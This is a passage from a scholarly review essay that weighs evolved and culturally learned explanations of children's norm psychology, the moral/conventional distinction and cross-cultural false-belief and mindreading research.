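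The sample was also narrow. Nearly all the children had parents of European ancestry, and most lived in homes their parents owned. By age nine, they had had plenty of time to learn that people behave differently in different places, so the study is weak evidence about where the ability comes from.

### What a shared timetable shows

House and colleagues reason that similarities in how children's response to normative information develops across very different societies support a universal human psychology for conforming to norms. Joan Silk, a member of the team, told ASU Now, "We are prepared to learn how to be good." The proposal goes back to Chudek and Henrich's evolutionary account.

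"Universal" can mean that something occurs everywhere or that everyone inherits it, and the experiments directly test only whether it occurs everywhere. Defenders of the gadget account can reply that by the age of seven, every child in these studies had spent years among people who smiled when she shared and objected when she grabbed. On that view, similar experience and general-purpose learning would produce similar development. Aime, Broesch and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, describe a similar disagreement about why toddlers in several countries help adults who drop things. Some researchers attribute this to a natural tendency, and others to requests, praise and punishment in daily life.

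Aime and colleagues tested 19 children in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, where people grow their own food and have no electricity or piped water. Like North American children, they helped more when an adult's intentions were clear than when they were ambiguous. But children on Tanna also have chores and adults who expect them to help, so the study doesn't show how children behave without that experience. Aime and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Indian mothers praised helping less than German mothers and were more punitive when children refused, yet Indian children helped more. The kind of feedback children get can therefore vary between societies, but researchers have not yet found a society where children get none.

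The age at which these behaviours begin also varies more than the word "universal" suggests. The videos about giving may have influenced children in Berlin and Phoenix before the age of four, but elsewhere the influence may have begun only at seven or eight. Children in Mexico began refusing to accept less than another child several years later than children in the United States did. The gadget account would predict that norms influence Berlin children earlier than Wichí children if Berlin children hear more talk about what is right, but nobody measured how much of this talk either group heard. According to Schroeder and colleagues, an American study of four- to nine-year-olds found that generous and selfish norms affected giving, but it found no clear change with age. *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood*, however, supports the view that norms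 begin to matter in middle childhood.

Some of the similarities and differences between societies come from the statistical methods. The age at which an effect becomes "reliable" depends on how many children took part, so a small sample makes development look late. House and colleagues' punishment model estimates each society's curve partly from the other societies' data. This is sensible when there are only 32 Shuar children, but it pulls their curve towards the average, so the curve's similarity to the others is weak evidence that Shuar children develop in the same way.

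A third explanation of the timetable is self-control, which requires neither a norm instinct nor a norm gadget. Children everywhere get better at controlling their impulses as they grow, and a child needs self-control to give away a sticker she wants to keep. This would explain why the Boston children knew what was fair years before they acted on it. Researchers could test this by having the adult in the video recommend a sacrifice for a reason unrelated to norms, such as giving up a token now to get a better prize later. If children began to follow this advice at the same age, the change in middle childhood would have little to do with norms in particular.

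### Schools, strangers and unfamiliar games

School is an obvious source of shared experience. Many children start at about six, shortly before the videos begin to have reliable effects in most places. Teachers then spend much of the day telling them what to do, and classmates object when they do something else. In Kanngiesser and colleagues' study, head teachers gave consent for the children in all five rural communities, so the researchers probably found them through schools. Children from seemingly very different societies may therefore all have attended school. Similar timing across societies could then be misleading, as it would be for reading, which children in many countries begin at about the same age because schools teach it then.

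The choice of societies also matters, because studies of adults in foraging, herding and horticultural societies have found marked differences in fairness. Blake and colleagues included no such societies, but the 2013 study by House and colleagues did. The punishment study had two rural groups, but they were its smallest samples.

School may also make the tasks easier, because a child who is used to sitting with an unfamiliar adult and answering questions is less likely to be confused by a board with trays and tokens. House and colleagues excluded 87 children who failed questions about the rules, which removed the most confused children but not those who understood the rules and found the situation odd. Kanngiesser and colleagues tested nobody under five because younger children in some rural places had often been too shy to take part, but differences in experience would be most informative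 at those ages.

The type of reward can also affect results. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that adults' decisions in a task designed for children depended on the reward offered. Blake and colleagues checked for this effect in children by comparing more and less valuable rewards within each society, and found the same pattern of responses to both.

An experimenter in the room may encourage children to be fairer than usual, or to do what the person in the video seems to want. Some children declined to punish generosity, which shows that this pressure has limits. But in the giving task, the adult who endorsed selfishness also gave children permission to keep more, so they could have done so out of either obedience or self-interest. A video in which the same adult only said what she liked would help to separate respect for a norm from deference to an adult.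 Schroeder and colleagues reduced this pressure by letting children answer at home, though the children still knew that researchers would see their choices.

### What would separate the two accounts

As with protest, researchers would need to record how much correction, praise and explanation each child gets. The evolved account gains support if the response to new norms develops at the same age regardless of how much feedback children get. The gadget account gains support if the response develops earlier in children who get more feedback, and general memory and self-control don't explain the difference. Medical Xpress reports that Kanngiesser's team wants to find out whether children learn how to react to rule-breaking from adults or from older children. Those findings would provide part of this record.

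School entry offers a natural experiment because, where schools admit children by date of birth, two children born a few days apart can start a year apart. They are equally mature, but one has had an extra year of classroom rules. Researchers could show both children the videos about giving and punishing. If the child with the extra year responded more strongly, school would partly explain the shared timetable. If they responded alike, school would be a less likely cause, though feedback at home could still be one.

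Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which children assigned to a mentoring programme became more prosocial than a comparison group and remained so two years later. In another experiment, children who were randomly allocated a preschool place had more egalitarian preferences in middle childhood. These results show that experience affects how generous children are, which is consistent with both accounts. They don't show whether experience also builds the ability to learn and follow norms. To test that, researchers would have to give children extra practice with many changing rules, then test them on norms that the practice hadn't covered.

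A clear effect of experience might not show that norm psychology is learned, because an inherited mechanism could also work better with more input. If extra feedback makes no difference, norm psychology could still be learned, since all the children may already have had as much feedback as a general learner needs. The most informative children would therefore be those with the least experience of normative talk, provided they were otherwise healthy and well cared for.

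## Interviews and surveys on moral and conventional rules

Since the 1970s, psychologists have interviewed children to find out whether they think some rules differ in kind from others, which experiments with games and puppets don't show. They ask, for example, whether hitting or wearing pyjamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. Some philosophers take this as evidence that people are born with a separate way of thinking about morality.

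### Turiel's task

Elliot Turiel devised the task because he disagreed with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg thought children under about six call an action wrong because they expect someone to punish it. If so, they should think about all forbidden actions in much the same way. Turiel suspected they already distinguish moral rules from conventions, which are local arrangements that help people coordinate. He took the task's questions from philosophers' attempts to define morality.

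The interviewer describes someone breaking a rule, then asks questions like these:

| Question | Expected answer about hitting | Expected answer about pyjamas at school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| How serious is it? | More serious | Less serious |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school or in another country? | Yes | No |
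| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone, or is unfair | There is a rule, or people don't expect it |

Turiel classifies a child's judgment as moral if the child thinks the action would be wrong whatever the authority said and wherever it happened. He classifies it as conventional if the child thinks that whether the action is wrong depends on both what the authority says and where it happens. The reasons children give help test his further hypothesis that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights.

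Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Turiel found the expected pattern in young children in several studies from 1978 onwards, and most children showed it by their fourth birthday. They and their colleagues also found it in Nigeria, the Virgin Islands and Hong Kong. Smetana found it in abused and neglected children, and James Blair found it in autistic children. Kohlberg was therefore wrong to think that young children treat all rules alike.

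But hitting is also worse than wearing pyjamas, which may explain part of the difference. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds, and tended to think the conventional rules more obligatory. If other researchers confirmed this result, many earlier findings might reflect how bad children think an action is rather than what kind of rule it breaks.

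### From an early distinction to an innate domain

In 1999 the philosopher Susan Dwyer argued that children distinguish moral from conventional rules so early, and in so many places, because they are born with something like a universal moral grammar. She modelled this idea on Chomsky's theory of language.

Some argue that the distinction between moral and conventional rules is innate. They observe that children draw it by about the age of four, and do so in very different societies. They also claim that children's experience is too limited to teach them the distinction. For example, a parent may say "Don't hit" and "Don't go out in your pyjamas" in much the same tone, and is unlikely to add that a teacher could lift the second ban but not the first. Some philosophers add that natural selection favoured the distinction.

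Turiel accepts the observations but rejects the claim about experience. As a constructivist, he thinks children work out moral concepts by reasoning about what happens to them and around them. In his main example, a boy at nursery pushes another child off a swing and hits him. A girl who sees this connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt. She compares what happened with what would have happened if the boy had waited his turn, and concludes, without having to be told, that people shouldn't hit each other. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Turiel (1976) presented preliminary observations from a project that looked for the experiences behind such concepts.

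The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turiel doesn't explain why the girl prefers that the victim be unhurt, or how she gets from that preference to a belief about what people ought to do. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron proposed in 2009 that evolution filled this gap with a "hard-wired proto-prohibition" on harming others, which they compared to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human even if another human orders it to. On their theory, children learn their rules from other people, and the inherited prohibition makes them treat the rules about harm as independent of authority. This prohibition is a much smaller inheritance than a moral grammar. An inherited dislike of other people's distress would be smaller still, and would explain the girl's preference but not her belief about what people ought to do.

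### Offensive acts that seem harmless

Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged Turiel in 1987 with interviews in a community around a medieval Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and in a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also strongly condemned an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, and a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. They treated the rules against these acts as moral rather than conventional, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with either act. The Indian participants considered hardly any of the rules they were asked about merely conventional.

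Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts rather than about what makes an act immoral. The Indian participants believed that the son's chicken dinner would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Someone in Chicago who believed these things might condemn the meals too.

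The reply is plausible, but it could be used to defend the harm hypothesis against almost any result unless researchers ask people whether they think anyone was hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* Their 360 participants were adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. The stories included a family who ate their dog after a car had killed it, and someone who cleaned a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities treated such acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally, and their emotional reactions predicted these judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt later wrote that social class had made much more difference than country.

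Haidt's team measured moral condemnation by asking whether someone should stop or punish the person committing an act, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was common. Smetana and others on Turiel's side object to this measure because people also punish breaches of convention. The study also omitted Turiel's question about authority, so it didn't test his definition exactly.

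Turiel's own research produced a similar difficulty. In a 1991 study of American students, many participants said that incest was wrong whatever the law or local custom, but they justified this by appealing to what is normal, natural or traditional rather than to harm. Turiel and his co-authors decided not to call these judgments moral. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because judgments that look moral but aren't based on harm no longer count against it.

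Others think strong feeling, rather than perceived harm, makes a rule seem independent of authority. Shaun Nichols tested this with disgust. In one of his stories, a dinner guest spits in his water before drinking it. Participants tended to think this was wrong even if the host had said anyone could do it. But when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly, 71% thought it affected the other guests. These participants were more likely to call it wrong despite the host's permission. Royzman (2011) reports that harm, broadly understood, also predicted judgments about incest between siblings better than negative feeling did. This conflicts with what Haidt's team found, and people may look for a victim after they have decided that something is wrong.

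Social class might affect how people answer the questions rather than what they value. A person has to reason about an imaginary society to say whether wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong if everybody had agreed to allow it. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that Americans who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that such acts would still be wrong. They suggested that weaker reasoning explains Haidt's class differences, but they didn't compare social classes. If practice with imaginary cases does affect people's answers, the task partly measures a skill that schools teach, which fits Heyes's view that people learn explicit normative thought from each other.

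### Harm that permission or distance seems to excuse

The studies of offensive acts tested whether people can see a rule as moral even when breaking it harms no one. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) instead tested whether people can treat harm as a matter for authorities to decide. Earlier researchers had nearly always used schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair, even in interviews with murderers. Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults, most of them in the United States, for an online survey. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each.

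In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. Five more stories similarly varied whether an act was allowed.

| Act | Called it OK when nobody had forbidden it | Called it OK when someone had forbidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
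| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

In another story, participants were much more willing to accept an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes if it happened 300 years ago than if it happened in 2004. The difference was smaller for slavery, which 11% called OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% called OK in the American South.

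Permission affected many people's answers, but in four of the six stories, most participants condemned the act even when nobody had forbidden it. The order in which people read the two versions also affected most of the results, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

A more serious problem with the stories is that a participant might object only to disobedience. For example, a teacher who spanks a pupil after her principal has told her not to is also disobeying him. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes To Avoid In Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, calls such situations "mixed-domain" and expects the usual pattern to return without them. He adds that whipping and spanking don't clearly wrong the person punished. Someone who thinks a drunken lookout deserves five lashes doesn't regard the whipping as an injustice.

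In 2015 Daniel Fessler and colleagues tried again with acts that are harder to justify, including rape and a man beating his wife without provocation. They interviewed people in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies, including the Shuar and the Tsimane of South America. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again as if an important person had approved of it, or as if it had happened long ago or far away. In all seven societies, people on average condemned the acts less in at least some of these circumstances.

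Fessler's team call this moral parochialism. They argue that people evolved to condemn wrongdoing mainly because doing so improves their reputation in their own community and protects them from punishment for staying silent. Wrongs that happen far away, or that local leaders approve of, should therefore trouble them less.

In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the same answers. In every society and for each change of circumstances, participants still called an act bad in 77% to 98% of the cases where they had first called it bad. The participants who changed their minds may have thought the important person knew something they didn't, such as a good reason for the man to slap his wife. Nobody had asked whether they still considered the act unjust. Piazza and Sousa think people regard harm as wrong everywhere when they see it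 as an injustice or a violation of basic rights.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory predicts weaker condemnation, not approval. They reported that people who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved of the act, more than nine to one when it was distant in time, and more than eleven to one when it was distant in place. Piazza and Sousa's percentages imply a smaller overall ratio, about three to one. When Fessler's team reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", the pattern still held in six of the seven societies.

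The ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. A participant who first called a rape "extremely bad" was already at the end of the scale, so any change in her answer, even a careless one, could only soften it. Asking some participants the same question twice, without changing the story, would show how much softening happens anyway. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it, since the ratios differed between authority and distance. But both sides' figures suggest that most people, in very different societies, still condemn rape and unprovoked beatings when a local authority approves.

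### Psychopathy as a test

If distinguishing moral from conventional rules depends on an emotional response to victims, people who lack that response should fail to make the distinction. James Blair thought children learn what is forbidden by seeing other people's sad faces. In 1995 he tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. The psychopaths treated moral and conventional offences alike, while the others distinguished them as most adults do. Blair later reported similar results for children with psychopathic tendencies. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really make moral judgments, and some concluded that psychopaths shouldn't be held morally responsible.

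Those are large conclusions to draw from ten people, and prisoners have a reason to condemn everything an interviewer mentions. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a version of the task that made this harder by making them choose between fixed answers. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished acts that would be wrong even without a rule from acts that would not. In a 2013 review of studies using this and other tasks, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that if psychopaths have any deficit in moral judgment, it is subtle.

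Aharoni's result makes it less likely that people need a strong emotional response to victims to distinguish moral from conventional rules. But even if Blair had been right, psychopathy would not have shown that the distinction is innate. A child who is unmoved by crying would also have trouble learning from it, just as a child who has trouble hearing the sounds in words may have trouble learning to read.

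### Did people invent morality?

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that a separate moral domain is a historical invention. On his view, every society has norms, but only some came to set certain norms apart as moral. If he is right, the distinction between moral and conventional rules that seems obvious to an American psychologist is part of the psychologist's own culture.

The interviews in Bhubaneswar fit this view, since people there treated so few rules as conventional. Mordecai Nisan's 1987 study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel also fits, since they gave mostly "moral" answers about everything he mentioned, including mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States gave intermediate answers, saying that no authority could change certain religious rules but that these rules did not apply to everyone. A domain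 with fixed boundaries should not produce so many different combinations of answers.

In studies in Mongolia (2016) and China (2020), Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues combined Haidt's kind of story with questions much closer to Turiel's, which makes their results harder to dismiss than Haidt's. Participants judged acts such as eating a pet dog that had been killed in an accident or defecating in a Buddhist temple. They often called an act harmless but still thought it would be wrong whatever the authorities said. This counts against Turiel's claim that moral rules are about harm, justice and rights. It doesn't by itself show that the participants had no moral domain, since theirs might cover more than those three concerns.

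The best evidence against Machery is that researchers find the basic contrast so easily. Young children in Nigeria and Hong Kong distinguished the offences that researchers expected them to, and they are unlikely to have learned to do so from Western philosophy. But most of these studies used mild schoolyard examples and never asked about blasphemy, marrying a cousin or speaking ill of the dead. They support the modest claim that people in many societies think of hitting differently from breaches of dress or manners. Machery could accept that claim and still deny that everyone sorts all their norms into two kinds.

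### What the distinction says about innateness

Where the distinction does hold, children's experience seems rich enough for them to learn it. Hitting another child makes him cry at nursery, in the park and at a grandmother's house, whether or not a teacher is watching, whereas wearing pyjamas away from home gets a reaction only from people who mind, and none at a sleepover or on pyjama day. By the age of four, a child could have noticed that the bad effects of hitting don't depend on where she is or who is in charge. Nichols used Turiel's findings to argue for innateness, but has since developed a theory of how children learn such differences between rules.

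The argument for a moral grammar has therefore not established poverty in the sense used by the poverty–wealth scheme. Researchers could test the learning explanation by teaching children a new action that upsets people in one place and pleases them in another. If children said the action was wrong only where it upset people, they would be drawing on what they had seen happen. To better test Royzman's inherited prohibition, researchers could look for children who had rarely seen the effects of a particular harm but still treated it as wrong even if it was permitted.

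Genes may still contribute to the distinction by making other people's distress unpleasant or hard to ignore. ManyBabies 4 did not find a reliable preference for helpers, which removes one piece of evidence for an early moral sense, but this result is little evidence about reactions to crying. Heyes could include an inherited sensitivity to distress among the small changes that help children learn, as long as it didn't include a concept of moral wrongness.

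The evolved account doesn't need a separate moral domain either. Sripada and Stich's model has a single database for norms of every kind, and Stich helped write the 2007 attack on Turiel's distinction. Evolutionary theorists have also explained both of the rival results from the seven societies. Fessler's team attribute parochial judgments to selection for managing one's local reputation, while Piazza and Sousa suggest that universal ones come from an evolved disposition to think in terms of fair mutual agreements. Because either result has an evolutionary explanation, interviews about what is wrong elsewhere can't show whether people inherited a mechanism for norms. The interviews also provide evidence only about commentary on norms, and the children interviewed have already had several years of conversation.

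## Mindreading across cultures and in children with little language

When a girl realises that her father smiles because he expected her to share, she is attributing a mental state to him. In Heyes's model, children build explicit norm psychology partly from this ability, called mindreading. Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, argue that adults pass on mindreading by talking to children, much as they pass on reading. If humans instead inherited a specialised mechanism for mindreading, one of the main components of the norm gadget would be genetic, though Heyes could still argue that children learn from other people how to apply mindreading to norms.

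### The false-belief test

Most research on mindreading is about when children understand that a person can believe something false. In the best-known test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and go for a walk. While Sally is away, a doll called Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will think the marble is. To answer "in the basket", the child has to consider what Sally believes. If Anne had left the marble alone, the child could have given the right answer just by saying where it was.

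Western children usually start to pass false-belief tests at four or five. But three-year-olds already correct a puppet that plays a game wrongly, so correcting it doesn't seem to require an understanding of false belief. They may still attribute simpler mental states to the puppet. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes children as progressing gradually from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

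In some versions of the test, researchers observe what the child does instead of asking questions. They give the child a chance to act, for example by helping someone open a box, or they record where an infant looks and for how long. Psychologists call mindreading explicit when people can put it into words, and implicit when it shows only in behaviour such as looking. Heyes and Frith's claim about culture concerns explicit mindreading.

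### Children in different societies

According to Sauciuc and Persson, children in China, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Samoa and Vanuatu appear to pass question-and-answer tests up to four years later than Western children, at about eight or nine in the latest cases. But in 2005 Tara Callaghan and colleagues reported that children in several societies began to pass at about the same age. Mayer and Träuble questioned this finding in the title of their 2013 article on Samoa, which Sauciuc and Persson list among the studies that found a delay.

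The order in which children learn about the mind varies too. Children in Australia and the United States usually understand that two people can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it. Children in China and Iran learn these in the opposite order. Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reply that languages and cultures may highlight different aspects of the mind. They add that nobody has found a society whose healthy adults can't attribute beliefs, desires and intentions, whereas writing is a recent invention. But adults everywhere might have this ability because children everywhere have similar experiences. BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* also asks why, if natural selection designed mindreading for social life, it differs so much across cultures and isn't more accurate.

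A child who passes the false-belief test late may have understood false beliefs for years. In his reply to Strickland and Jacob, Frith mentions that many Pacific islanders believe it is impossible, or very difficult, to know another person's thoughts and feelings. A Samoan child raised with this belief may know where Sally will look but be reluctant to say what Sally thinks. Or she may have heard so little talk about thoughts that she hasn't learned to reason about them. The test underestimates her understanding in the first case but detects a real effect of culture in the second. Children's mistakes could help to tell these cases apart. A reluctant child should stay silent or say she doesn't know, while a child who overlooks Sally's belief should confidently choose the object's real location.

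Japanese children's results depended on how they had to answer. Frith cites a 2006 study by Naito and Koyama in which children had to explain why an actor searched for his chocolate in the wrong place. Japanese children talked about where the chocolate was, or about a social rule (he had promised to do so), rather than about what he thought. In another study, Japanese children were not delayed when they only had to point to show what the actor would do. At least part of the Japanese delay therefore seems to be in talking about beliefs.

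The answer about the promise also concerns norms, because these Japanese children seem to have treated an expectation as a rule instead of as someone's belief. Heyes's model allows this. Children could therefore be slow to talk about beliefs without being slow to reason about norms.

Children could also pass the test later because it is unfamiliar, as could happen in the sharing games. Sauciuc and Persson report that children in different societies perform similarly on tests that require no words, which suggests that the underlying ability is the same. However, these comparisons mostly relied on whether a child looks toward the place where an actor is about to search, which has turned out to be an unreliable measure in toddlers.

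### Deaf children and a young sign language

Societies differ in schooling, wealth and family life as well as in how people talk about the mind. Deaf children allow a closer comparison, because even within one society they differ greatly in their access to conversation. Native signers learn to sign from deaf parents and can join in family conversation from the start. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom sign little while the child is small. These children can see what people do but miss much of what they say about it. If children learn mindreading from conversation, deaf children with hearing parents should pass false-belief tests later than native signers. Heyes cites a 2012 study by Marek Meristo and colleagues, who work with deaf children, as part of her evidence that conversation matters.

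Nicaraguan Sign Language is so young that researchers could compare people who had learned it at different stages of its development. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on two cohorts, one that had learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states and another that had learned it later, when it had more. According to Heyes, people in the first cohort were less likely to pass a false-belief test, although they were ten years older.

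Their age matters to two rival theories of how children learn to read minds. In one, children notice what goes on in their own minds and use this to understand other people. In the other, they form hypotheses about behaviour and test them, as scientists do. Both theories predict that the first cohort should have done better, because its members had had ten more years to learn in either way. The result also counts against the view that people fail because they can't hold back their own knowledge of where the object is, since the older signers were well past the age at which weak self-control is a plausible explanation.

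But because its language was very young, the first cohort may have had fewer ways of describing events in general, not just thoughts, and so less conversation of every kind. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of rich language than for the importance of mental-state words. A nativist could also say that an inherited mechanism needs language to develop fully, but that would be a considerable retreat from the claim that infants can read minds before they talk.

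Hearing children also differ in how much they hear about the mind. Heyes takes two kinds of study as evidence that children learn mindreading from instruction. She cites research by Mele Taumoepeau and Ted Ruffman on how mothers talk to their children about mental states, and training experiments, including one by Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello. Adults can teach mindreading without knowing it. A father who says "She's sad because she thought Granny was coming today" connects a visible emotion to a belief the child can't see.

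Studies of mothers' talk are correlational, like those of family talk about norms, so they can't by themselves show that the talk improves children's mindreading. Shared genes are a less likely explanation here, because a twin study found that genes had little influence on differences in mindreading between five-year-olds. Training experiments are better evidence of a cause, but a successful one shows only that talk can speed up the development of mindreading. Children might still develop it without the talk, only more slowly. The Nicaraguan comparison is valuable because the older signers had already had plenty of time to develop mindreading.

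Children start to learn from such talk early. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes an eye-tracking study of 199 children aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. Even the younger children distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the certainty of "know". In tests that require a spoken answer, children usually don't make this distinction until they are four or five. The toddlers may have learned only that people who say "know" tend to be right, which doesn't require a concept of belief. But on the gadget account, children would build that concept from this kind of partial knowledge.

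### What infants look at

If infants understand false beliefs before they can follow a conversation, they cannot have learned about them from what people say. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence of such early understanding. They showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place, and the toy moved to another place while she was away. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, the infants looked longer when she searched where the toy now was than when she searched where she had left it. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so these infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

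Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, used an eye tracker to record where 25-month-olds looked before an actor on a screen did anything. The children looked to where she was about to act, even when they could have predicted this only by taking her false belief into account.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this second result. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to repeat it with 48 two- and three-year-olds. They then ran a more tightly controlled experiment and failed again with 78 children aged 25 months, though they succeeded with 115 adults. Two of the original researchers joined a further attempt, described by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate,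 Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds. Even when the children didn't have to consider the actor's beliefs, only about half looked to where she was about to act, no better than if they had guessed between the two places. Because the films didn't get the children to predict her actions, the experiment is only weak evidence that two-year-olds don't understand beliefs.

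The ManyBabies 2 project began with the simpler question of whether toddlers distinguish an actor who knows something from one who doesn't. Its members included Baillargeon and Southgate as well as sceptics such as Josef Perner. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 703 adults clearly distinguished knowledge from ignorance in where they looked, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not show the predicted difference. The method did get toddlers to predict actions in pilot studies, where they only needed to know the actor's goal. The toddlers in the main study may not have understood the difference between knowing and not knowing, or they may have understood it without showing it. The study did not test false beliefs, and its method is unlikely to settle whether toddlers understand them until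 it can detect that toddlers understand ignorance.

All these failures concern looks that anticipate an action. Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long infants looked after an action, which may be more reliable, but it is less clear what this measure reveals. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, used it with 16-month-olds but replaced the actor with another person, who had no reason to share her belief. The infants still expected the new person to act on that belief. Someone who understands beliefs would know that they belong to particular people. The infants may have associated the toy with a place without attributing a belief about its location to anyone.

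Toddlers' judgments of other people may be better evidence of early understanding. Woo (2022) reports in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that toddlers judged agents by their intentions, even when a well-meant action turned out badly because the agent was wrong about where a toy was. Adults similarly excuse someone who causes harm by mistake. Other laboratories need to repeat the experiment, since infants' preference for helpers also looked convincing until ManyBabies 4 failed to replicate it.

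### One system or two

If some of the infant findings hold up, theorists have to explain why three-year-olds still give the wrong answer about Sally. On two-system theories, an early system tracks other people's perspectives quickly and efficiently, while a later one reasons about beliefs with more effort. Frith, who holds a view of this kind, thinks people use the first system to predict what someone is about to do and the second to explain and justify actions. Culture would then mainly affect the second system, which fits the findings from Japan.

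Heyes doubts that the early system reads minds. She suggests that general-purpose processes respond to the colours, shapes and movements in these experiments and produce the same looking behaviour. She calls this "submentalizing". For instance, an infant might look longer when an actor searches in the new place because the infant has never seen the actor reach there.

Evidence from adults supports both views. Doing a second demanding task at the same time interferes with explicit mindreading but not with implicit mindreading. Some autistic adults pass explicit tests but don't look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. These differences would be surprising if a single system handled both explicit and implicit mindreading. Jacob replies that some tasks may demand more effort from the same system, and that autistic adults may use their ability only when a question prompts them.

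Sauciuc and Persson describe an experiment with great apes that is harder for Heyes to explain. Some of the apes had learned that a barrier was opaque, and others that a barrier which looked the same from a distance was see-through. The apes then watched scenes in which such a barrier might have kept an actor from seeing an object move. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked ahead to where the actor should have wrongly expected the object to be. The colours, shapes and movements on view can't explain why the two groups differed. But the experimenters measured anticipatory looking, as in the studies that failed with toddlers. If the result is sound, the early system doesn't depend on conversation, but it isn't uniquely human either.

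Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) reconcile the findings differently in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*. They propose that children first understand beliefs practically, when they interact with someone who is misinformed, and only later theoretically. A toddler might stop her mother from looking for her keys in the wrong drawer, yet be unable to say what a doll in a story thinks.

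### Reading minds and reading print

Heyes and Frith point out that mindreading and print reading both recover meaning from signs, depend on dedicated areas of cortex, can be impaired by heritable disorders, and vary between cultures around a universal core. People learn to read print, so none of these features shows that mindreading is innate. Heyes says the comparison was meant only to rebut these arguments for innateness, and that her evidence that mindreading is culturally learned comes from research on what adults say to children.

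Strickland and Jacob object that children need years of laborious teaching to learn to read print, but nobody teaches them to attribute beliefs. They also argue that children understand false beliefs long before they can pass the usual test. To pass, a three-year-old has to hold back what she knows about the marble, and the way the experimenter asks the question may draw her attention to where it really is. Francesca Happé adds that people may assume by default that others' beliefs are true. Sauciuc and Persson cite experiments in which even toddlers passed classic tests once researchers removed disruptive and unnecessary parts.

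These arguments make a three-year-old's failure hard to interpret. They are less able to explain why the older Nicaraguan signers fail, or why some children still fail at eight, because people of these ages should have enough self-control to pass. Nativists would have to show that something else about the test leads these people to fail.

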